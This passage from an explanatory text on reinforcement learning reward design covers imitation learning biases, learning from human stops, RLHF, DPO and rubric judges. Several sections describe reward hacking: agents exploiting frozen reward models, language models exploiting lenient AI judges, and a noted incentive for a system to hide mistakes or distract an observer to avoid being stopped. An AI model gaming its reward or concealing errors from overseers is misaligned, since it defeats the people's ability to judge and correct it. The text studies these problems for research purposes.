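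The agent in these tests could update every cell, which is impossible in a large environment. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mostly updated cells near the agent, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. All values started at zero and most rewards were positive, so familiar cells looked better than unfamiliar ones and the agent stayed near them. Starting the reward model at a realistic average might help, but they didn't test this.

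### Adding a pit to the grid

If an episode can end only at the goal, a trainer can avoid positive circuits by giving only negative reward. The agent then heads for the goal because reaching it is the only way to stop the penalties. Knox and Stone added a pit that is closer to the start than the goal is, and in the episodic version the same strategy teaches the agent to jump into the pit.

The continuing version with full updates still did best, though the differences were smaller than before and each group had only 14 to 16 trainers. In the episodic version, the agent with local updates did better than the one that optimised its reward almost perfectly. Knox and Stone suspect the weaker optimiser was less likely to find the positive circuits. They recommend short-sighted learning for practical use, and continuing tasks with far-sighted agents for research.

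In a continuing task, however, falling into the pit no longer cuts off later rewards. The corridor robot's owner would have to criticize the fall enough to make up for this, and people tend to criticize too little.

### Rewards from demonstrations

A person who can do the task may prefer to demonstrate it. In *behavioural cloning*, a model learns to predict the expert's action in each state. Small errors take it into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, so the errors accumulate.

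*Adversarial imitation learning* reduces this problem by letting the agent practise in the environment. A second network, the *discriminator*, takes single steps by the expert and by the agent, and estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. The agent receives more reward for steps with a higher D. The discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour, so the agent has to imitate the expert more and more closely.

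Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

All three rise with D, so each gives its highest reward to the same step, the one that looks most like the expert's. But the reward after an episode ends is zero, so they differ in whether they encourage the agent to take another step. An agent that receives only positive rewards gains by prolonging the episode, which is *survival bias*, while one that receives only negative rewards gains by ending it, which Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call *termination bias*.

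Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show how survival bias can make an agent prefer a loop to the expert's own path. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A perfect discriminator for these two behaviours would give the following values:

- The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2 and the positive formula gives 0.69.
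- The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10.
- The step back from 2 to 1 never appears in the demonstrations, so D and the reward are both 0.

With γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 1.78 and the loop has a return of 2.44. The discriminator classifies the step back as non-expert, but the lowest reward it can give is zero, so the agent steps back without a penalty and then repeats a step that earns 0.69.

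Jena and colleagues derive the discount factor at which this starts to matter. They assume that a discriminator gives a fixed positive reward for the expert's action and zero for any other. This is the detour beside the goal with x = 0, where looping earns a higher return than going straight to the goal when γ is above about 0.62. If wrong actions instead receive a penalty as large as the reward for right ones, as the third formula allows, x is 1 and looping never earns the higher return.

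In some tasks, survival bias looks like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with a discriminator that always gave D = 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 on every step and learned nothing from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, because episodes ended when the robot fell and staying upright longer therefore earned more reward.

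### Shifting learned rewards

The formula that can give either positive or negative rewards gives mostly negative ones at the start of training, because an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end their episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with simulated drivers in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*. Episodes end when a car crashes or leaves the road, so drivers with mostly negative rewards have a reason to crash quickly. Earlier work had added 5 to every reward, but this is too little if the discriminator is very good at spotting simulated drivers, so a better discriminator can produce worse driving. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the added amount in every round of training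 to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

In an existing driving model, this change reduced the share of vehicles that collided from 1.09% to 0.67% on one set of traffic recordings and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. Drivers were slightly closer to the real vehicles' positions in the first set and slightly further away in the second. The researchers still had to choose the target, and the best values were 9 for one set and 33 for the other. When they set it too high, the drivers prioritized staying on the road over driving like people. *HuMBLE* (2026) also shifts rewards deliberately, adding a constant positive reward per step to discourage early endings in locomotion training.

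Robot arms often need the opposite shift, because their episodes end when they succeed. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), Scherer, Watson and colleagues warn that an arm with positive learned rewards may "stay alive" and never complete its task. As a remedy, they describe subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward, which makes them all negative. This would be a bad choice for the simulated drivers, and for any arm that could also end an episode by dropping or breaking something.

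### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues wanted a method that works without knowing whether an ending is good or bad. They write each ending as an absorbing state and let the discriminator judge that state like any other. In practice, they add one more number to the state, which is 1 after the episode has ended and 0 before, and set all the other numbers to zero after the end. The algorithm appends this state to the expert's finished episodes and to the agent's. With r_abs for the discriminator's reward in the absorbing state, the return from the last real step becomes

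r_last + γr_abs/(1 − γ)

where r_last is the reward for that step. If the expert finishes the task and the agent wanders, the absorbing state appears mostly in the demonstrations, so it earns a high reward and the agent learns to finish. If the expert stays upright and the agent falls, it appears mostly in the agent's episodes and earns a low reward.

In the three-state example, suppose the absorbing state earns 0.69 per step, as it would at D = 0.5, and the other rewards stay the same. The expert's path then returns about 69.7 and the loop about 69.0. Looping still earns a little extra along the way, but delaying the rewards after the goal by two steps reduces the return by more than that.

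Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. People provided the demonstrations in virtual reality. With the positive formula and no correction, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations. With the full method, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The method also reuses old experience, which cut the practice needed by a factor of about 10 on average across their experiments.

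But the absorbing state looks the same however the agent got there, so the discriminator gives the same reward after a failure as after a success. That reward may be much larger than what the agent loses by making a mistake on the last step. Jena and colleagues tested this in five small grid tasks. In the first two, only success ends the episode. In the other three, opening the wrong door, opening the doors in the wrong order or touching lava also ends it.

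| Reward | Reach a goal | Use a key | Open the red door | Open red, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

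The correction did worst in the task with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one counted as success. Its 26% success rate is what an agent would achieve by opening a door at random. The simple formula with both signs did best overall. However, the agents had 1,000 demonstrations, and Kostrikov and colleagues' warning about early endings may matter more when a task is harder to imitate. Jena and colleagues also built their own version of the correction, which couldn't reuse old experience, and averaged their results over only three training runs.

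A natural fix would be to give the discriminator the last real state along with the end flag, so that it could distinguish a goal from a pit. It would then need enough examples of each ending to score them separately.

### Benchmarks that one bit can solve

The constant-reward results complicate comparisons of imitation methods. The documentation of the imitation library, a collection of imitation and reward-learning algorithms, warns of the same leak that Burda and colleagues described, in which the rule for ending episodes reveals information about the reward. A constant positive reward is enough for pole-balancing, and a constant negative one for mountain car. An algorithm can therefore solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward, and some reward formulas fix that sign before training starts.

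The library's developers argue that the absorbing-state correction doesn't solve this, because it removes the advantage of an algorithm whose built-in reward sign happens to suit the task by letting every algorithm exploit the same leak. They recommend testing only in episodes of fixed length, where a constant reward doesn't favour any policy. By default, the library raises an error if a user trains an adversarial method on episodes of varying length. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from single steps and can't exploit the length of an episode.

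They allow exceptions, such as a robot hand whose task is to solve a Rubik's cube but whose episodes end if the robot falls over. An agent can learn little about solving the cube from that ending, though researchers should still disclose it. The objection is about what a benchmark score proves, so it doesn't count against using the correction on a real robot whose episodes do end at success or failure. Researchers who can't avoid episodes of varying length can at least report how well an agent does with a constant positive reward and with a constant negative one. That baseline can be high, as with the hopping robot that reached a third of the expert's score.

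### Endings as the only sign of failure

The same leak can be useful when an agent has no other way to learn what counts as failure. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) trains contrastive goal-reaching agents in tasks where failure ends the episode. These agents learn which states tend to follow which actions, and they tend to overestimate dangerous actions. If an action ends the episode in failure nine times in ten and leads to the goal the tenth time, every future the agent records leads to the goal.

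The method corrects for the futures lost when an episode ends in failure, both when it trains the network and when it chooses actions. It needs only one bit to mark such episodes. Across navigation and walking tasks, the corrected agents survived more often and reached more goals.

### When a person ends the episode

A person can also give feedback by stopping the agent. A passenger might stop a self-driving car because the ride has become uncomfortable, without being able to say which manoeuvre was to blame. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) try to infer what bothered the passenger from the timing of such stops.

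Their model assumes that each action in each state has a hidden cost c, and that the costs add up in the observer's mind. At every step, the observer ends the episode with probability

1/(1 + e^(b − C))

where C is the total cost so far and b sets how patient the observer is. Suppose b = 6 and each unpleasant manoeuvre costs 1. The chance of a stop is then 0.2% per step after a smooth ride, 12% after four such manoeuvres and 50% after six. Costs can also be negative, so that good driving makes up for earlier mistakes.

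The chance of a stop depends on the total cost C of the ride so far, so the state has to include C, much as it had to include the first turn in the two-room task. The agent doesn't know the cost of each action, but it can estimate these costs because it observes at every step whether a stop occurs. If it makes the same manoeuvre many times and the ride continues, the cost of that manoeuvre is probably low. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Learning is slow when stops are almost certain or almost impossible, because one more mistake then barely changes the probability of a stop.

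The practical algorithm cuts each ride into overlapping windows, on the assumption that passengers forget old mistakes. If a passenger stops a ride at step 50, the ride gives 49 examples without a stop and one with. Three neural networks learn to predict the stops by assigning a cost to each step. The agent uses the lowest of their three estimates so that it doesn't avoid actions it has hardly tried. The algorithm uses the probability of not being stopped as the discount factor.

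This means each mistake lowers the agent's expected reward without a separate penalty. If the passenger has already put up with four bad manoeuvres, a fifth raises the chance of a stop on that step from 12% to 27%. An agent that expects 50 in future rewards loses about 7.5 on average. As with Milosevic and colleagues' shortened horizons, an agent that expects negative rewards has the opposite incentive, because it gains from being stopped. Tennenholtz and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assuming rewards between 0 and 1.

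### Results with simulated and human stops

Tennenholtz and colleagues built a driving game in which the agent earns rewards for overtaking on a five-lane road. In one version, the simulated passenger dislikes the car collecting coins, but the agent isn't told this. For another, five people watched recorded drives and marked 512 points where they would have ended the ride because of "continual discomfort". The researchers trained a model on these stops to act as the passenger. They also added hidden costs to four simplified Atari games, such as one for leaving the paddle at the side of the screen in Breakout. The table gives the average reward over five training runs for the driving game and two of the Atari games.

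| Method | Coins | Human stops | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores why episodes end | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| learned costs | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| learned costs, also subtracted from rewards | 6.0 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| learned costs, ordinary discounting | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

With a fixed penalty, the agent learns that a stop is bad but not which of its earlier actions led to it, and learning the costs worked better in all four columns. A network with a memory could in theory have learned the pattern by itself, but it scored only 3.4 with the coins and 5.0 with the human stops. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept the learned costs but went back to ordinary discounting. Also subtracting the costs from the rewards improved the results with the human stops but worsened them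 in the other three columns, so a designer would have to test it for each task. The results barely changed when the algorithm assumed that the passenger's memory was half or twice its real length.

The agents drove only for a model of five people's stops, never for a live person, and the scores measure reward collected, not passenger comfort. This training also rewards an agent for preventing stops. In the driving game, an agent can prevent them only by driving in a way the passenger accepts. A system that could distract the observer or hide its mistakes would gain just as much by doing so, because the algorithm's only feedback is whether the episode continued.

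## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

When a passenger stops a car, the algorithm can infer that the ride was bad, but not what the passenger would have liked instead. People can show what they prefer by watching two examples of behaviour and choosing the better one. They don't have to be able to do the task themselves or score the agent's performance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such choices to train agents in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, and developers later adapted the approach to language models such as ChatGPT.

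### The training loop

An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person can watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people about less than 1% of the agent's experience. They used the answers to train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts a reward for each step, and the agent learned from the predictions. The method repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the algorithm cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
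2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or answers "can't tell", in which case the algorithm discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, so that the clips people chose have higher total rewards.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards.
5. The improved agent produces new clips for people to compare.

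A comparison took people three to five seconds on average. The researchers chose which clips to show by training three reward models and picking the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The researchers asked people to compare clips instead of scoring them because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. In the simulated robot tasks, a model trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained to predict each clip's exact total reward, which a program supplied. This was probably because the totals varied so widely in size. In Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

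### From choices to rewards

The reward model learns through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of the predicted rewards in clips A and B. The predicted probability that a person chooses A is

P(A) = e^(R_A)/(e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1/(1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

If the sums are 3 and 2, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

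In training, the error for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. The update raises the chosen clip's total and lowers the other clip's total, and it is larger when the model gave the choice a lower probability.

People sometimes press the wrong key, and the plain formula assigns a large error to such mistakes. If the sums differ by 10, choosing the worse clip once gives an error of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which limits the error to about 3.

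### The unknown zero point

If the two clips each last 25 steps and the reward model adds 1 to the reward for every step, the sums become 28 and 27, and the predicted probability is still 73%. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether the rewards are all too high or too low by the same amount.

In the corridor, where the agent gets a bonus of 10 at the goal, a reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step fit such comparisons equally well. But with +1 per step, the agent gets the most reward by wandering.

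Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero. In a task that can end, this could make the best policy keep changing with the agent's recent behaviour. Suppose the pit in the corridor carries a penalty of 100. An agent moving at random lasts four steps on average and reaches the goal one time in five, so its average reward per step is (−4 + 2 − 80)/4 = −20.5. Subtracting this average changes the reward for an ordinary step from −1 to +19.5, so the best policy is to wander. Once the agent wanders, its average reward before the shift rises towards −1, the shifted reward for an ordinary step falls towards zero, and heading for the goal becomes the best policy again.

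Their experiments avoided this problem because they had removed every episode ending that depended on the agent's behavior, mainly to keep the endings from giving away information about the task. In some of the robot tasks, an episode normally ends when the robot falls over. They replaced this ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons.

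In the Atari games, lost lives and game endings were hidden from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode even though the game still restarted. In some experiments, a program compared clips in place of a person, and it applied a penalty for each ending in every game except Pong. The human contractors were told to treat a clip that showed a death as "definitely bad" and a clip that began after a death as average play.

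Without endings, the unknown zero point is harmless, but people's choices have to supply most of the agent's reason to avoid dying.

Knox and colleagues found a way to keep the endings. If an episode ends partway through a clip, they fill the remaining steps with an absorbing state whose reward is fixed at zero. Take two three-step clips from the corridor, one that enters the goal on its first step and another that enters it on its third:

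| Reward per step | Goal on first step | Goal on third step | Predicted choice of the faster clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9 | −1 − 1 + 9 = 7 | 88% |
| +1 | 11 + 0 + 0 = 11 | 1 + 1 + 11 = 13 | 12% |

If people mostly choose the faster clip, the reward model can now learn to penalize each step. This assumes that people assign zero value to the time after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues aren't sure they do, since an agent that finishes early might be free to do something else useful.

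### Results on robots and Atari games

With 700 comparisons, agents in eight simulated robot tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Feedback from people ranged from half as efficient as the program's feedback to equally efficient, except in one task where it was better. In that task, the contractors were told to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright, which helped it learn.

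When the program supplied 1,400 comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. This can speed up learning, but it can also lead an agent to pursue that behaviour for its own sake.

The results with 5,500 human comparisons in seven Atari games were more mixed. In the driving game *Enduro*, the agent beat one trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In *Q\*bert*, it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

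The method is most useful where nobody has written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright using 900 comparisons, which were made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg using 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results show what the method can do with raters who know exactly what they want.

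### Agents that exploit a fixed reward model

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like the clips it trained on, and the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens if all the comparisons come from the start of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the game's reward, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

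In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that even a reward model from a successful run can fail in this way. They froze the final reward models from successful runs in nine games and trained new agents on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly, and their predicted rewards rose dramatically while their game scores collapsed.

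If people keep comparing clips during training, an agent may still find such a loophole, but the behaviour then appears in the clips and people can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in score during ordinary training, but they saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was fixed. This protection depends on people recognising the problem, which is easier in an Atari game than in a long legal argument.

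A reward model can also differ from the game's score because people value things the score doesn't measure. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, people penalised dying, which the score doesn't, and preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This preference sometimes trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

### Whether people add up rewards

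Adding up the rewards in a clip ignores where the agent starts and ends. Suppose two clips begin in the second cell of the corridor, and the agent steps right in one and left in the other. Both steps have a reward of −1, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, although most people who know the goal is to the right would choose the step to the right.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which is the return the agent gives up by not acting in the best way. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

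V(first state) − (sum of rewards + V(last state))

where V is the value under the best policy. Without discounting, the first three cells of the corridor have values of 6, 7 and 8. Stepping right has a regret of 7 − (−1 + 8) = 0, and stepping left has a regret of 7 − (−1 + 6) = 2. Using negative regrets in place of summed rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 88% of people choose the step to the right.

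Regret also solves the problem of the zero point. If adding a constant to every reward changes which actions are best, it also changes the regrets, and therefore the predicted choices. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best policies.

To test the idea on people, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. It loses 1 for each move, or 2 on brick roads, and it can collect coins and avoid roadblocks. The workers then chose between pairs of three-step paths. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

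The table compares several models of these choices. The last column converts each model's average error into the typical probability it assigned to the choice a person made.

| Model of the person | Average error | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| weighted mixture | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret fits better than summed reward, but neither predicts individual choices well. The researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pairs. The weighted mixture shows where regret falls short. People gave the value of the last state almost as much weight as the rewards along the way (0.94 to 1), but the value of the first state only about half as much (0.53). They seem not to have allowed enough for a van's good starting position. A reward model fitted to such choices could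 reward an agent simply for staying in good positions.

Knox and colleagues then trained reward models on the choices. The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often when there were few comparisons, but both models did when there were many. When the researchers removed the clips that end early, the summed-reward model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. So in this game, the unknown zero point lowered performance far more than the wrong assumption about how people choose.

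### Why the wrong assumption often works

Most algorithms still assume that people choose by adding up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine what such an algorithm learns if people choose by regret instead. The "reward" it learns for each action is the negative of that action's regret, so it is zero for the best action in every state and negative for all others. This is the shaped reward that a perfect potential would give, so the best policies don't change.

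A model fitted to limited data is less exact. The agent may find a loop with a positive total and never finish if the model's rewards are slightly too high, or end an episode it should continue if they are slightly too low. The researchers compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Including clips that continue into the absorbing state brought the best action's score closer to zero in each state, but didn't remove the bias.

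Researchers can also try to get people to choose in the way the algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to calculate either summed reward or regret in the delivery game. Their choices were then a significantly better fit for the model they had learned. When people trained in one game and chose in another, the training still worked for summed reward but not for regret, possibly because it was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller and less consistent effects.

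Christiano and colleagues may have influenced their contractors in the same way. They told the contractors to judge only events visible in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which is close to asking them to judge by summed reward.

### Comparing whole answers

For language models, people usually compare two complete answers to the same question. The reward model is often a language model with an extra output that produces a single score, and developers train it with the same Bradley-Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to question x, scores of 3 and 2 again mean a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

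The zero point is unknown here too, and it can differ between questions, so an answer that scores 5 on one question isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another. As with verifiable rewards, this does little harm in training, because each answer receives only one score.

Knox and colleagues point out that in conversations, developers commonly train each reply as if nothing followed it, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0 between turns. Ordinary comparisons of single replies can't show which discount factor would be right. If a developer instead added up the scores over a whole conversation, the zero point would matter again. Mostly positive scores would encourage the model to keep the user talking, and mostly negative scores would encourage it to end the conversation early.

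### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

A language model can write a vast number of answers that no reward model has seen. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty when the model being trained gives an answer a higher probability than the starting model did. In the setup that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, a copy of the starting model supplies the penalty, and the PPO algorithm updates the policy. With π₀ for the starting model, the quantity to maximise is the average of

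r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Under the best policy, this quantity is the same for every answer to a question. If it weren't, moving a little probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would raise the average. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

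Suppose the starting model gives a mediocre answer 70% of the time, a good one almost 30% of the time, and nonsense once in 10,000 attempts. The reward model scores these answers 2, 4 and 9, but their true quality is 2, 4 and 0.

| Penalty strength β | Mediocre | Good | Nonsense | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 70% | 30% | 0.01% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 46% | 54% | 0.2% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
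| 1 | 23% | 73% | 3.6% | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 12% | 88% | 8.4 | 0.5 |

As the penalty weakens, true quality and the reward model's score at first improve together. Then the score more than doubles while true quality collapses, a pattern called *over-optimisation*. A developer who chose by the reward model's score alone would pick the worst policy in the table.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect by using a stronger reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the stronger model's score. This happens even when the language model isn't trained further, in *best-of-n sampling*, where a program generates n answers and keeps the one that the imperfect model scores highest. With the numbers in the example, the program would pick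 the nonsense 0.16% of the time from 16 answers, but 63% of the time from 10,000.

A reward model can predict people's choices well on a test set and still fail like this, because training pushes the language model towards the answers that the reward model overrates most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style among the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the finished model with new human judgements and deliberately difficult prompts.

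### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, a method by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a question. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. That leaves the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

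P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(h_B − h_A)), where h = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

This formula uses only the language model and its starting copy, so a developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO works because the reward's zero point doesn't matter when people compare two answers to the same question.

With β = 0.1, predicting a 73% preference for A requires the odds of A against B to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Raising the probability of each token in a 500-token answer by about 2% would be enough.

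Pan and colleagues describe DPO as efficient and stable, but note that it relies on a fixed set of comparisons and can't adapt as the model's behaviour changes. The Pong agent's reward model had the same limitation. A developer can reduce the problem by collecting comparisons of the model's latest answers and training again, though this makes the method less simple. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a related method for tasks with many steps, contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy directly from comparisons by assuming that people choose by regret.

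### AI judges and rubrics

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often have another language model make them. Pan and colleagues warn that AI judges tend to favour text like their own and that the order of the answers can affect their choices. Developers can check for this order effect by presenting each pair in both orders, but people still have to check whether the judge's choices match their own.

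Some judges use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. For a medical question, the rubric might give 3 points for naming the likely cause, 2 for explaining when to see a doctor and 1 for plain language. An AI judge checks each criterion, and a program combines the results into one reward, such as 5 out of 6. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for both open-ended tasks and tasks with checkable answers. In mathematics, for instance, a rubric can penalise a faulty step that happens to lead to the right result. One project in the survey got better results by combining rubrics with automatic checks than by using either alone.

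A rubric lets people see what the reward is for, which is difficult with a single score from a neural network. But the reward still depends on the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can tolerate errors in the reward, but it describes a strong dependence on the judge's quality as the drawback of using rubrics.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used medical and scientific questions to measure this dependence. They trained models with one AI judge and evaluated them with a panel of three leading models from different families. With a weak judge, the training reward rose a lot, but the panel's scores didn't confirm the gains. The weak judge often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or only hinted at a required point. The models exploited these errors more as training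 went on.

Stronger judges greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The rubrics were also incomplete. Even when a strong judge applied them, training favoured answers that judges without a rubric rated worse overall. The models mostly got better at including what the rubrics listed, while their answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A better judge can apply the listed criteria more reliably, but someone still has to notice what's missing and add it, much as people in the Atari experiments had to keep comparing new clips.

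## Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Checks, comparisons and rubrics score a system's behavior, not its motives. A language model might write honest reports because its developers want honesty, or because it expects honest reports to score well. Both motives produce the same reports in training and earn the same reward. The difference shows only when the grader makes mistakes, changes its criteria or stops checking.

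### A coin at the end of every level

For *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple platform game. They rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

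The reward correctly described what the researchers wanted, but running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't distinguish between them. Similarly, an agent that walks to the goal in the corridor may have learned "go to the goal" or "go right", and both return 5.8. If the designer swaps the goal and the pit, going to the goal takes one step and returns 9, while going right ends in the pit after four steps and returns −3.9.

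In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents carry over to new situations. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the training environments drove how the agents generalised.

A designer who notices the problem can move the coin around during training, so that running right no longer reliably earns the reward. This works only if the designer can create training situations in which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behavior, which is harder when the wrong goal is the reward itself.

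### Reward as a cause of learning

Many researchers have assumed that a capable enough agent would make reward its goal. The safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues against this in his influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that a reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent's network led to it, and that these computations need not have anything to do with reward.

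Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations behind that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button changes its own network. But training has strengthened only its decisions about rubbish, so the robot has no particular reason to press the button. If it cares about tidying, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

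Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. One argument for expecting such agents is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. For example, if an agent receives a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people care about many other things.

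Turner also considers algorithms with convergence guarantees. If drugs on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, such an algorithm would eventually send the agent there. But a real-world agent that explored as widely as the guarantees require would soon destroy itself.

Turner therefore advises designers to ask what each reward would teach the agent, instead of looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise. The essay refutes the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward optimisers by definition, but it leaves open how often training produces them in practice. Turner acknowledges that if an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, training will strengthen those thoughts too.

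### Planners and learned learners

Some agents are built to pursue reward. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, searches through future moves for those with the best estimated chance of winning. Best-of-n sampling similarly generates several outputs and picks the one with the highest reward-model score. In 2023 Turner added a note to "Reward is not the optimization target" limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO.

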